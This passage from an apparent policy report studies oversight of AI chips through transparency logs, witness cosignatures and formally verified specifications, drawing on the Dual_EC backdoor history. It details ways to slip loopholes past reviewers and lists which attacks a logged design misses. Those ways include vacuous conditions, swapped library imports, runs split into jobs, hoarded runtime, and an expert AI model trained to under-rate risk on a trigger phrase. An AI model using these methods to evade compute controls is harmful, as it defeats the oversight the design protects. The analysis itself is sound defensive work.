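| 2003 | X9, a standards committee for the American finance industry, adds Dual_EC to a draft |
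| October 2004 | NIST staff ask where P and Q came from, and hear that the NSA has said not to talk about it |
| January 2005 | Two inventors at Certicom, a cryptography company, begin to patent the attack and ways to prevent it |
| 2006 | Researchers show that the output is slightly biased, and NIST publishes the standard |
| July 2006 | Certicom's patent application, with examples of the attack, becomes public |
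| August 2007 | Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson present the attack at a cryptography conference |
| Late 2007 | Security writer Bruce Schneier raises it in *Wired*, and NIST replies that it has no plans to withdraw the method |
| September 2013 | The press reports on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and NIST advises against using Dual_EC |
| 2015 | NIST publishes a revised standard without it |

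One reviewer, the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, dates NIST's first version to 2007, but the other sources agree on 2006. He also reports that members of the X9 working group knew about the possible trapdoor in 2005, before NIST published the method. NIST advised against the method about six years after the conference talk and removed it about two years later.

The leaked documents described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and to influence standards. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the panel, concluded that Dual_EC very probably contained an NSA trapdoor. Preneel found no proof that NIST had been complicit, but did not have the documents needed to rule it out.

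### Why the warnings had so little effect

NIST told Schneier it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number, but nobody outside the NSA could have supplied such evidence. NIST staff later told the panel that they had asked "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when they should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. If they had asked that, the attack Certicom described in 2005 would have been reason enough to reject the method.

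NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Dual_EC, so it deferred to the NSA. Kelsey (2015), writing from inside NIST, adds in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that the editing committee ignored or minimised outside criticism and kept poor records. The NSA also argued that existing devices used the method. Preneel calls this argument very weak, since two devices can communicate without using the same generator. NIST could have allowed new values of P and Q without breaking anything.

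Discarding more bits would have fixed the bias and, as a side effect, the trapdoor, because an attacker would face 2^128 guesses if each output left out 128 bits instead of 16. NIST could also have generated P and Q itself in a public ceremony, as Felten suggests. The standard included a procedure for choosing other values verifiably at random, but it advised readers to use the originals, and NIST's certification programme required products to include them. According to Kelsey, it seems that nobody ever used the procedure.

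NIST, X9 and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) all adopted the method, but much of the text they approved was the same. NIST and the NSA worked together on both American versions, and ISO received X9's draft in 2003. Reviewers of AI chip rules could also mistake repeated approval for independent review if they counted signatures without asking how many signers had examined the specification themselves.

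Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) note in *Dual EC* that the Dual EC random number generator was much slower than the alternatives and its output was more biased, so developers had little technical reason to choose it. Even so, more than 50 certified products included it, and some versions of a widely used commercial encryption library made it the default. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues found in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* that an attacker who held the secret number behind the generator could decrypt targeted traffic in the encryption software they tested.

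### How a specification can be wrong while every proof is right

Dual_EC omitted a requirement that nobody know how P and Q were related. A specification for AI chips could go wrong in several ways, and the following example, in simplified logic, contains most of them. It caps a workload's arithmetic operations and limits where it can send data. Size is in gigabytes.

```
import Counting version 3          (defines ops)
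Cap := 10^26
Ordinary(x) := size(x) >= 1 and size(x) <= 4096
Safe(w) := for every input x,
             if Ordinary(x) then
               ops(w, x) <= Cap
               and destinations(w, x) are all in Approved
```

Now suppose that the approvers sign a new version in which one line has changed:

```
- Ordinary(x) := size(x) >= 1 and size(x) <= 4096
+ Ordinary(x) := size(x) <= 1 and size(x) >= 4096
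```

No number is both at most 1 and at least 4,096, so no input is ordinary. The "if" clause therefore never applies, and Safe(*w*) is true for every workload *w*. The same two-line proof works for a spreadsheet and a forbidden training run, and the checker is right to accept it. Logicians call such a statement vacuous, and an honest author could write one by accidentally swapping two symbols.

Four other kinds of fault also leave the proofs valid.

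| Fault | Change | What the chip then accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted behaviour | Somebody deletes the line about destinations | A workload that sends a model's weights to any address |
| Moved threshold | Cap becomes 10^28 | Runs 100 times larger than before |
| Changed import | "version 3" becomes "version 4" | Runs whose operations the new library undercounts |
| Wrong model of the world | None | Twenty jobs that together form one forbidden run |

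A changed import is easy to miss because the altered definition is in another file. Suppose version 3 of the library counts every addition and multiplication, while version 4 counts each multiplication of two matrices as one operation. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes about 2 billion operations, so a run of 10^27 operations made up entirely of these multiplications would register as 5 × 10^17 and fit easily under the cap. If the specification imported "the latest version", its own text wouldn't change. Each log entry should therefore contain a hash of every file that the specification imports, directly or indirectly, and the chip should refuse any file whose hash isn't in the entry.

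The specification can also be wrong from the start. The example counts operations per workload, so a developer could split a run of 10^27 operations into 20 jobs of 5 × 10^25, each passing its partly trained model to the next through an approved address. Each job would have a valid proof, and a reader would find no suspicious edit. The flexHEG tables of operation counts are designed to prevent this by attaching the totals to the data.

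### Faults in the checker

A flawed checker can be worse than a flawed specification, which lets through only the programs that satisfy it. If an attacker finds one proof of "0 = 1" that the checker accepts, they can use the same trick to prove that any program meets any specification, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

Randy Pollack, a researcher in formal logic, separated two questions in his 1998 essay *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*. The first is whether a file is a proof in a given formal system. This question is mechanical, so a chip could answer it, and a sceptic can settle it by running a small independent checker. The second is whether the proved statement means what people think it means, which is an informal question that a chip could not answer because someone has to read the statement and its definitions.

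Proof assistants, the programs mathematicians and engineers use to write formal proofs, have soundness bugs that let them accept a proof of something false. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, who built a verified checker for the proof assistant Coq, estimated in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq's core. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed in 2015 that Isabelle/HOL had let users derive a contradiction from definitions with hidden circularity. Researchers usually discover such bugs by looking for them, and most existing proofs survive the repair, but a chip has to withstand people who look for bugs in order to exploit them.

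The 300-line checker that Tegmark and Omohundro cite is far smaller than Coq's core, and most people could read it within a day. The chip could also require two checkers, written by separate teams in different programming languages, to accept each proof, so an attacker would need a proof that exploited both. This protects against coding mistakes but not against a flaw in the logic itself, which both teams would faithfully implement.

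Pollack's other question also affects how people read the log. Freek Wiedijk later showed that several proof assistants could print a statement that meant something different when the same program read it back in. An approver could exploit this with custom notation, for instance by making "<=" stand for another relation. Readers should therefore take the exact file that the chip uses and display it in their own software with all custom notation expanded.

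### Where verified systems have failed

Studies of software with formal proofs suggest that mistakes tend to be in the parts the proofs don't cover. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs by testing C compilers with randomly generated programs. They tested CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof of correctness, for about six years of processor time and found no errors in its proven middle stages, although they had found errors of that kind in every other compiler they tested.

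CompCert's unproven parts did have faults. In one case, the formal model of a processor omitted the limit on how large a number certain instructions could contain. CompCert's proof was correct for the modelled processor, but the real one couldn't run the code. This is the "wrong model" fault from the table, made by careful people with no motive to hide it.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong answers to clients. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on mistaken assumptions about things such as networks and files. Others were in the specifications and verification tools, and none was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

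These studies are small, and they counted honest mistakes. Someone planting a fault would put it where reviewers were least likely to look, and the studies indicate where that is. A reviewer with one week to examine an approval for AI chips should probably spend most of it on the specification's assumptions about hardware and networks, and leave the proofs to the checker.

### What would help reviewers

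The simplest aid is a readable list of differences between one version and the next. It would make the flipped symbols, the deleted line and the new cap easy to see. But seeing a change is different from understanding it. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper announced that unknown attackers had added code to its products. Caudill (2015) shows one change as it appeared to researchers, a string of 64 hexadecimal digits in place of another:

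```
- 2c55e5e45edf713dc43475effe8813a6...
+ 9585320EEAF81044F20D55030A035B11...
```

Researchers first suggested that the value changed in Juniper's software was a coordinate or perhaps a public key. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, identified it as Q, a constant in the Dual_EC random number generator. The new value let an attacker decrypt Juniper customers' traffic without altering it. Caudill notes that Juniper's repair restored the old value and kept Dual_EC.

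Approvers could make differences between specifications more informative by publishing a workload that the new specification accepts and the old one rejects, or a proof that no such workload exists. For the flipped symbols, one example is a run of 10^27 operations, which readers who know no logic would easily understand. Software can search for such examples, though no program can find one in every case.

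#### Written reasons

A list of reasons would have exposed Dual_EC's weak point, since the only justification for P and Q was that the NSA had generated them in a secure, classified way. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another member of NIST's panel, recommended banning any constant whose origin nobody can explain. He also wanted NIST to track and resolve every comment before publishing a standard. Aarne and Petrie propose a similar rule for flexHEG hardware, under which rival states would have to justify each design choice over the alternatives. They cite Dual_EC as a precedent for the kind of flaw they fear.

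Written reasons can be false, and Kelsey concludes that procedural changes at NIST, such as naming NSA co-authors, answering every public comment and accepting comments outside the official period, might help "but mostly they're not enough". He puts more weight on independent expertise and a different relationship with the NSA.

#### Workloads that must fail

Approvers could also maintain a list of forbidden workloads and attach to each new specification a proof that it rejects all of them, which the same checker could verify. A workload with 10^27 operations on an ordinary input would expose three of the five faults in the example, since the vacuous version, the higher cap and the undercounting library would all accept it. A second workload, one that sends data to a forbidden address, would be needed to catch the omitted line. Neither test would reveal the split run, because each examines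 one job at a time.

A dishonest author could write a specification that rejects only the listed workloads. To prevent this, reviewers could log salted hashes of some extra tests before the approvers publish, then reveal those tests during the waiting period. The list also needs workloads that must pass, or a rule that stopped every chip would satisfy it. Tests would not have caught Dual_EC's trapdoor, however, because the generator behaved the same whether or not anyone knew *d*.

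#### Rival reviewers

A reviewer who would suffer from a loophole has a strong reason to find it. NIST had no such reviewer inside the process, and its main source of expertise was the agency with a motive to weaken the standard. Aarne and Petrie suggest having two rival blocs each build a security processor to the same requirements, with the device locking if their outputs differ. Approvers could apply the same idea to rules by having each bloc write its own specification and making the chip require proof that both are satisfied. A planted loophole would then work only if the other bloc's specification had it too.

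This doubles some of the proving work, and a program must satisfy whichever bloc is stricter on each point. Both blocs might also share a mistaken assumption, for example that no one can move a model between data centres without using the network. States outside both blocs would have to trust them not to collude.

#### AI reviewers

Evidence on how well AI systems review specifications is indirect, because the best-known tests ask models to write them. In VERINA, a 2025 benchmark of programming tasks in the proof language Lean, the strongest model tested wrote a sound and complete specification for only about half the tasks. Newer models would probably do better. Another 2025 study, *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, re-examined a popular set of 488 competition problems and found that the formal version of more than half of them didn't match the ordinary-language version. Researchers had used that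 set for years to measure how well AI proves theorems, and many of them evidently checked the statements much less closely than the proofs.

Neither study measured how often a model finds a fault deliberately hidden in a specification, which is the figure approvers would need. An AI reviewer can still be useful without being trustworthy if it has to support each objection with an example, which could be a workload and a proof that the new specification accepts it. The checker would confirm the proof, and people would only have to judge whether they wanted that workload to run. This would also limit false alarms like those that overwhelmed Cloudflare's staff. But a model's failure to find a fault is only weak evidence that none exists, particularly if a model from the same company helped write the specification.

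### The dispute over specifying AI safety

There is reason to be optimistic about review because there would be few specifications to check. Preneel thinks that NIST issued so many documents that cryptographers were too tired to review them all. By contrast, he notes, the open competitions that produced the encryption standard AES and the hash function SHA-3 drew reviewers from around the world. A chip scheme might change its specification a few times a year. If each version fits on two pages and reviewers have an incentive to find faults, the world's specialists could examine every line. Dual_EC partly supports this view, since outsiders and committee members worked out the attack without access to secrets. The failure came afterwards, when NIST weighed their argument against its trust in the NSA.

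That history is less reassuring about how quickly a harmful approval would be recognised. Shumow and Ferguson spoke more than a year after the standard appeared, well after a 90-day waiting period would have ended. Certicom's patent application described the attack sooner, but Project Bullrun says the company never drew public attention to it. Under the flexHEG rules, the approvers would also decide what to do about an objection, as NIST did.

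Critics doubt that anyone can write down the rules that matter most. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that "don't drive humanity extinct" is a complex requirement and propose starting with easier ones. They consider it quite easy to state that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Even this rule depends on a model of the computer, which may not cover an attacker who reads a password from the machine's power consumption. And an attacker who steals valid credentials would satisfy the rule. AI could help people write the specifications, but somebody would still have to check its suggestions.

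Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcement "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing". They expect reviewed templates to help, since many agreements concern recurring matters such as payments and bookings. They also argue that it can be easier to state a forbidden outcome than to list every safe action. For a self-driving car, "no crash" is far shorter than a rule for every case of braking and steering. The difficulty then lies in the model of the road, which a reader has to check for errors like those found in CompCert's model of a processor.

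Some clauses need a judgement that no formula can make, such as whether a hotel suits a family. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an expert for these, such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and treat its answer as the truth. For AI chips, a clause might require an expert to rate a training run's biological risk below 3 out of 10. The clause would be easy to read, but its effect would depend on an AI model with billions of parameters. The log could hold the model's hash, and testers could run the model on thousands of cases, but nobody could review it line by line. A signer who wanted a loophole could train the expert to give low ratings whenever a certain phrase appeared in the application.

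Much of the disagreement therefore depends on which rules the chips would enforce. A device can check operation counts, approved destinations and valid signatures, and a careful reader can check a page of rules about them if the imports are fixed and the assumptions stated. The early flexHEG designs would enforce rules close to these. A rule that a model must never help to design a weapon depends on what people do with the model's answers, which the chip can't observe. Until someone can state such a rule without relying on an appointed expert, a public log would let readers see that the approvers had changed it, and possibly test it, but they would have little chance of finding a fault that its author had carefully hidden.

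## Covert, coerced and stolen approvals tested against a logged design

The web already has transparency logs, with witnesses in trial use, and the flexHEG reports describe chips that check approvers' signatures, but nobody has combined the logs and witnesses with such chips. The illustrative design below does so, using parts that are already in use or come from published proposals. The combination is untested, and the numbers are only examples.

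### The approvers, logs and entries

Five approvers, each a state or group of states, control the chips' rules. Ten organisations act as witnesses, and no single government can compel more than three of them. A chip requires seven cosignatures, enough to withstand three dishonest witnesses. Every witness also acts as a mirror by keeping a full copy of the logs.

The design puts licences in one log and everything else in a second, the rule log. If the approvers add 60 entries of 20 kilobytes each to the rule log every year, it will hold 12 megabytes after ten years, which is small enough for a chip to read in full. The licence log could grow by four million entries a year, so each chip checks only its own licence there. A real scheme would also need spare logs in case one fails.

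Each entry has a type, a version number, a hash of the entry it replaces, start and expiry dates, and signatures. The other contents depend on the type.

| Entry | Other contents | Approvers who must sign | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Draft of a rule for the others to sign | 1 of 5 | None |
| Specification | Full text, and a hash of every file it imports | 5 of 5 | 30 days |
| Device code | Source of the proof checker and acceptance rule, build tools, hash of the binary | 5 of 5 | 60 days |
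| Keys and thresholds | Complete list of keys for approvers, witnesses and log operators, with every threshold and wait | 5 of 5 | 60 days |
| Extension | The version it prolongs, for at most 30 more days | 3 of 5 | None |
| Licence | One chip's number | 1 of 5 | None |
| Objection | Hash of the entry it blocks, and a reason | 1 of 5, with a separate key | None |

Caps and other numbers are part of a specification's text, so changing one requires all five signatures. Chips reject a specification if the log holds only its hash. The design has no permanent workload approvals, because nobody could withdraw them.

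Any one approver can stop a waiting rule from taking effect by objecting to it, since any approver could have blocked the rule by not signing it. Approvers keep their objection keys apart from their signing keys, so that a thief who steals one doesn't automatically get the other.

### The acceptance rule

The chip receives an approval A, an inclusion proof, the whole rule log and two checkpoints. The *early* checkpoint already covers A, and the *late* checkpoint is the newest.

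```
accept(A, proof, early, late, rule_log):

  1  signers(A) >= stored.needed[A.type]
  2  included(A, proof, early)
  3  cosigners(early) >= 7 and cosigners(late) >= 7
  4  consistent(early, late) and consistent(stored.checkpoint, late)
  5  root(rule_log) = late.root
  6  A.version >= stored.version[A.family]
  7  not blocked(A, rule_log)
  8  time(late) - time(early) >= stored.wait[A.type]
  9  fresh(late) and A.start <= time(late) < A.expiry

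  if every line is true:
      stored.checkpoint := late
      stored.version[A.family] := A.version
      install A
  otherwise:
      keep the current rules until they expire
```

Lines 1 and 3 count each organisation once, however many keys it holds. Line 5 shows that the operator left nothing out of the log it delivered. In line 6, an extension has the same family and version number as the rule it extends. Line 6 is a form of the rollback protection that Petrie and Aarne describe.

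Line 7 checks the rule log for a valid objection, a newer version whose start date has passed, and an earlier, fully signed entry with the same version number. For a licence, the chip checks the signature, cosignatures, inclusion proof and dates against the licence log and skips the lines about waiting and versions.

### Judging age without a clock

Line 8 needs no clock inside the chip, because each cosignature includes the time the witness signed. The chip takes the median of the seven times. If at most three witnesses are dishonest, the median lies within the range of the honest witnesses' times, so the dishonest ones can't make a new entry look 30 days old.

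Line 9 is harder. A chip that only receives data can tell that the date is at least as late as the newest timestamp it has seen, but can't tell how much time has passed since. Syta and colleagues built a service that solves this with a random number:

1. The device picks a random number and sends it to the service.
2. The service collects the numbers it has received, every ten seconds in the prototype, and puts them in a Merkle tree.
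3. The witnesses cosign the tree's root together with the current time.
4. The device checks an inclusion proof for its own number.

Nobody could have prepared the reply before the device chose the number, so an attacker can't replay an old reply. Syta and colleagues suggest that a software update service could use the same method to prove that an update is current. For the chips, the log operator would add the root of the number tree to each checkpoint.

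Staff at a data centre without a network could carry the numbers out on a memory stick. If the data centre had 100,000 chips, they could first combine the chips' numbers into a separate tree and send out only the 32-byte root. Each chip would then need 17 more hashes, or 544 bytes, and outsiders wouldn't learn how many chips there were.

The chip also has to repeat the check, because otherwise its operator could withhold later checkpoints. Suppose each fresh checkpoint lets the chip run for 30 days, which it measures by counting its own clock cycles. Slowing the clock would not help the operator, because the chip's work would slow down too. But the operator could switch the chip off and use its 30 days of running time years later, under rules that everyone else had abandoned.

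That allowance could be large. Petrie and Aarne put Nvidia's H100 chip at about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so 100,000 chips could do about 5 × 10^26 operations in 30 days. If a new rule had lowered the cap from 10^27 to 10^26, the hoarded time would be enough for a run five times the new limit. An allowance of three days would cut the total to 5 × 10^25, but a four-day outage of the log would then stop every chip. A clock with its own battery inside the enclosure would be better, because the allowance would run out even while the chip was off.

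### Stolen approver keys

One stolen signing key is enough to issue a licence, though not a new rule or an extension, so a thief could license smuggled chips. The licence has to be in the log, where the key's owner can find it by comparing the log with its own records and cancel it with its objection key. The cancellation would reach the chips at their next check, after at most 30 days of running time.

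A thief with all five signing keys could log a harmful specification, but any one of the owners could block it within 30 days. If each owner had an independent 80% chance of noticing in time, there would be a 99.97% chance that at least one would notice. Their chances might not be independent if all five used the same monitoring software. If the thief also had all five objection keys, the owners could only warn people.

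A thief who stole an objection key could block every new rule, including the one replacing the stolen key. Chips should therefore ignore an objection if the entry it would block only replaces the key that signed the objection. The other four approvers could still object to that entry if it looked wrong.

### A secretly signed extension

The secret extension that Aarne and Petrie describe would mostly fail. Suppose version 8, a stricter rule, enters the log on 1 March and takes effect on 31 March. On 5 April, three of the five approvers sign an extension of version 7. If they keep it out of the log, chips reject it at line 2. If they log it, everyone can read it, and chips reject it at line 7 because version 8 has already taken effect.

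The three could also extend version 7 before 1 March, but the extension would be public and would last at most 30 days. Their remaining option is to isolate some chips from the log before version 8 starts. These chips could run under version 7 for up to 30 days before stopping. The design reduces an indefinite exemption to a limited one, provided no more than three witnesses are dishonest.

### A rule sent to one data centre

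Chips reject any unlogged rule, wherever they are. In *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency* (Freedom to Tinker, 2016), Bryan Ford, one of CoSi's designers, considers a way around this for phones. A government might make Apple sign a doctored version of iOS labelled 11.2.1, the same as the genuine release. Witnesses would then see two programs with one version number. If the doctored version were labelled 11.2.1.1 instead, they would see a signed version that hardly anyone had received. Either would attract scrutiny.

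For AI chips, the witnesses should report a duplicate but still cosign, because nobody can remove an entry from the log and a refusal would block every later approval. Line 7 handles the duplicate by having chips accept only the first fully signed entry with a given number.

Entries also have no field for a location, so a new specification applies to every chip. Conspirators would have to hide the exemption in the text, for example in a clause that allows any workload whose data begins with a particular 32-byte string. If the rule contained only a hash of that string, nobody else would know the string itself. Readers could still see an unexplained constant, as they could with Dual_EC, and a single approver could object. If nobody questioned it, the exemption would go unnoticed even though it was published in the log.

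### Compulsion, and the Apple–FBI dispute

On 16 February 2016, the FBI invoked the All Writs Act of 1789 to demand Apple's help with an iPhone that one of the San Bernardino attackers had used. Granick (2016), in *Reflections on the FBI's Attempt to Dragoon Apple Into Subverting iPhone Security*, describes the aim as a forensic bypass of the phone's passcode lockout. According to Ford, the FBI could probably have written the bypass software itself. But it needed Apple because iPhones accept only software signed with Apple's key.

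Apple published the order the same day, although it had reportedly asked for the order to be sealed. Ford suspects that the FBI wanted a public fight to set a legal precedent. He contrasts the case with that of Lavabit, an email provider Edward Snowden had used, from which the government secretly demanded master encryption keys. The FBI later announced that it might not need Apple's help (The Society Pages, 2016), and the government dropped the case before an appeal court ruled on it.

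CoSi's designers worry mainly about secret orders. If phones required cosignatures from witnesses in many countries, Apple could still obey an order to sign software, but the signature would be useless until the witnesses had seen that software. Syta and colleagues call this a "Ulysses pact" because the company gives up the ability to cooperate secretly before anyone demands it.

The writer Cory Doctorow had already used the comparison in a 2015 newspaper column, which Henry Baker quoted to a cryptography mailing list in *Ulysses pacts* (2015). Doctorow argued that if an agency knows a doctored update will fail and raise an alarm, "there is absolutely no reason even to try". Boing Boing's *Using distributed code-signatures to make it much harder to order secret backdoors* (2016) describes the witness scheme as making such orders "infinitely harder".

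Suppose secret access is worth 10 to an agency, access that everyone knows about is worth 2, and the burden of getting the order is 3. The agency would gain 7 from the order without a log but lose 1 with one, so a log would deter it from seeking the order.

A log would not have discouraged the order in the San Bernardino case. The phone's user was dead and the FBI had the phone, so access would have been about as useful with publicity as with secrecy. Logging discourages compelled approvals most when the target would change their behaviour on finding out, or when somebody could retaliate.

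Governments can also reduce a log's effect by compelling signers openly, as the FBI did, or by forbidding them to explain an entry. The entry would still be public, with a date and a list of signers, because the chips wouldn't work without it. But silenced signers couldn't say they had signed under duress, so readers might mistake a coerced rule for an ordinary one.

Leichter (2017), in *Blockchained code signing*, objects that no technical measure can help if a government tells Apple to build a modified system and sign it like any other release. He is right about a backdoor that goes to everyone, but the log still prevents Apple from sending the modified system to one person while everyone else gets the normal one. A backdoor in the general release would also put the government's own staff at risk, and security researchers could find it at any time.

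Another option is to control the witnesses, just as Ford says the American government could coerce two log operators under a system like Certificate Transparency. The illustrative design limits each government to three witnesses, but governments could get around that limit through secret agreements with each other.

A government can also avoid signatures by exploiting a software bug or a physical weakness. Logging would make these methods more attractive by comparison.

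AI chips with five approvers under different governments are harder to subvert than phones with one signer, because a state can't issue legal orders to a foreign government. A state could still threaten weaker approvers with sanctions or the loss of military protection. If all five gave in, their harmful rule would be public for 30 days and then take effect. Outsiders could protest, but only an approver could object in a way the chips would recognise.

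### A dishonest log operator and its witnesses

Even if the log operator and all ten witnesses conspired, they couldn't forge an approver's signature. They could only help to hide an approval from people who had enough approvers' keys. How well they could hide it depends on the number of dishonest witnesses:

- With up to three, only one version of the log can get seven cosignatures, so chips reject the hidden one.
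- With four to six, both versions can pass, but the hidden one still needs a cosignature from at least one honest witness, whose public copy will contain the approval.
- With seven or more, the conspirators need no honest witness, and the approval can stay hidden.

Four dishonest witnesses could also falsify the median time and skip the waiting period. Monitors might therefore find the hidden approval only after chips had started using it.

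### Changes of keys, thresholds and code

Conspirators might hide a change of keys or thresholds inside a routine flexHEG update. In the illustrative design, chips accept keys and thresholds only from a dedicated type of log entry, which gives the complete list each time. Readers can compare the old and new lists line by line, and an approver whose key had disappeared would have 60 days to object.

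Device code is the greater danger. Ford points out that a doctored update can switch off a check meant to run after installation. The acceptance rule avoids this by running first, but new device code could replace the rule itself. If version 9 had a hidden instruction to accept anything signed with a certain key, conspirators would need to log only that version and could keep all their later approvals secret.

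Outsiders can rebuild the binary from the published source, but they still have to find the hidden instruction. The chip's designers could put the acceptance rule in permanent memory so that no update could alter it, but then they could not fix a mistake in it, such as the one in Sigstore verification software that counted one log twice. A better compromise might be a very small rule in replaceable code, with two independently written versions that must agree.

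Conspirators could also replace honest witnesses gradually. If each entry could change only one witness, and each change had to finish its 60-day wait before the next, replacing seven would take seven public entries and 420 days. But if four of the ten witnesses closed at the same time, the approvers couldn't log any replacement, because the remaining six couldn't supply the required seven cosignatures. The first list should therefore name reserve witnesses that chips would accept after a long outage.

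### Chips made with different root keys

Every check depends on the keys that the manufacturer initially installs. If a factory put an attacker's keys into some chips, those chips would accept the attacker's approvals, backed by valid proofs from the attacker's own log. The public log would contain no record of this.

Only checks on the chips and factories can catch it. Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. The chance of sampling at least one of *n* altered devices is 1 − 0.999^*n*:

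| Altered chips | Chance that the sample contains one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Raising the rate to one in 100 would give a 63% chance of sampling at least one of 100 altered chips, at ten times the cost. The test would also have to detect the alteration. An altered chip could return the correct keys when queried, so testers would need to physically examine its memory and circuits.

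Aarne and Petrie would also distribute finished chips to customers at random, so that a conspirator couldn't arrange to buy the altered batch. They want someone other than the manufacturer to test each guarantee processor, and representatives of each major bloc to be present in the factories. A factory worker might also report the alteration. Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work among their methods for checking AI agreements, but warn that loyal accomplices or good liars could defeat the first two.

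### An approver that refuses to sign

Any approver can block a new specification by withholding its signature. A logged proposal makes this visible, since the other four can publish their signatures and identify the fifth. But readers can't tell a refusal on principle from a slow committee or an attempt at blackmail.

Extending the old rules takes three of the five approvers, so any three can stop every chip by refusing and letting the rules expire. Licences are harder to block because each needs only one signature, so all five approvers would have to refuse to stop a particular chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest this arrangement for states that fear someone might disable their chips.

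Aarne and Petrie also describe a more dangerous kind of refusal. A state might discover how to break the controls on a large number of chips and then refuse to sign any stricter rule or repair. Extending the old rules would still constrain its rivals' chips but not its own compromised ones. The log would record only that one approver had not signed. They think this possibility alone might make agreements based on binding rules unacceptable to key states.

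### A harmful rule approved in the open

If all five approvers sign a specification with a loophole and nobody notices within 30 days, the specification meets every condition of the acceptance rule. The chips then run the forbidden work even though the log has worked as designed. An approver that discovers the loophole on day 31 can no longer object, and replacing the specification takes all five signatures, including that of any approver that benefits from the loophole.

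Expiry limits the damage. If a specification expires 90 days after it starts unless three approvers extend it, three that want it gone can let it lapse, though this would also stop all the legitimate work that depended on it. Three approvers that liked the loophole could renew the specification every 30 days, but everyone would be able to see them do it.

### Results

| Attack | Result | What the result depends on |
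|---|---|---|
| One stolen signing key | Prevented for rules, exposed for licences | The owner compares the log with its own records |
| All five signing keys stolen | Exposed, and prevented if one owner objects in time | The thief doesn't have the objection keys |
| Secretly signed extension | Prevented, except for up to 30 days of running time on isolated chips | At most three dishonest witnesses |
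| Unlogged rule sent to one data centre | Prevented | The chip's own code and keys are genuine |
| Exemption hidden in a public rule | Missed unless a reader questions it | Someone examines unexplained clauses and constants |
| Coerced quorum of approvers | Exposed but not prevented | Readers recognise the harm, and the state has something to lose from publicity |
| Log operator with up to three witnesses | Prevented | Chips count organisations, not keys |
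| Log operator, four to six witnesses and enough approvers' keys | Exposed, perhaps too late | Monitors read every witness's copy |
| Log operator, seven or more witnesses and enough approvers' keys | Missed | Nothing in the log can reveal it |
| Quiet change of keys or thresholds | Exposed, and any approver can block it | The approvers read the new list within 60 days |
| Hidden instruction in new device code | Missed unless a reviewer finds it | Reviewers have the source and can rebuild the binary |
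| Chips made with different root keys | Missed by the log | Factory sampling and physical tests are the only technical defence |
| An approver refuses to sign | Exposed but not prevented | The others log the proposal and their signatures |
| Harmful rule approved in the open | Missed unless someone recognises it within 30 days | Skilled readers, and an approver willing to object |
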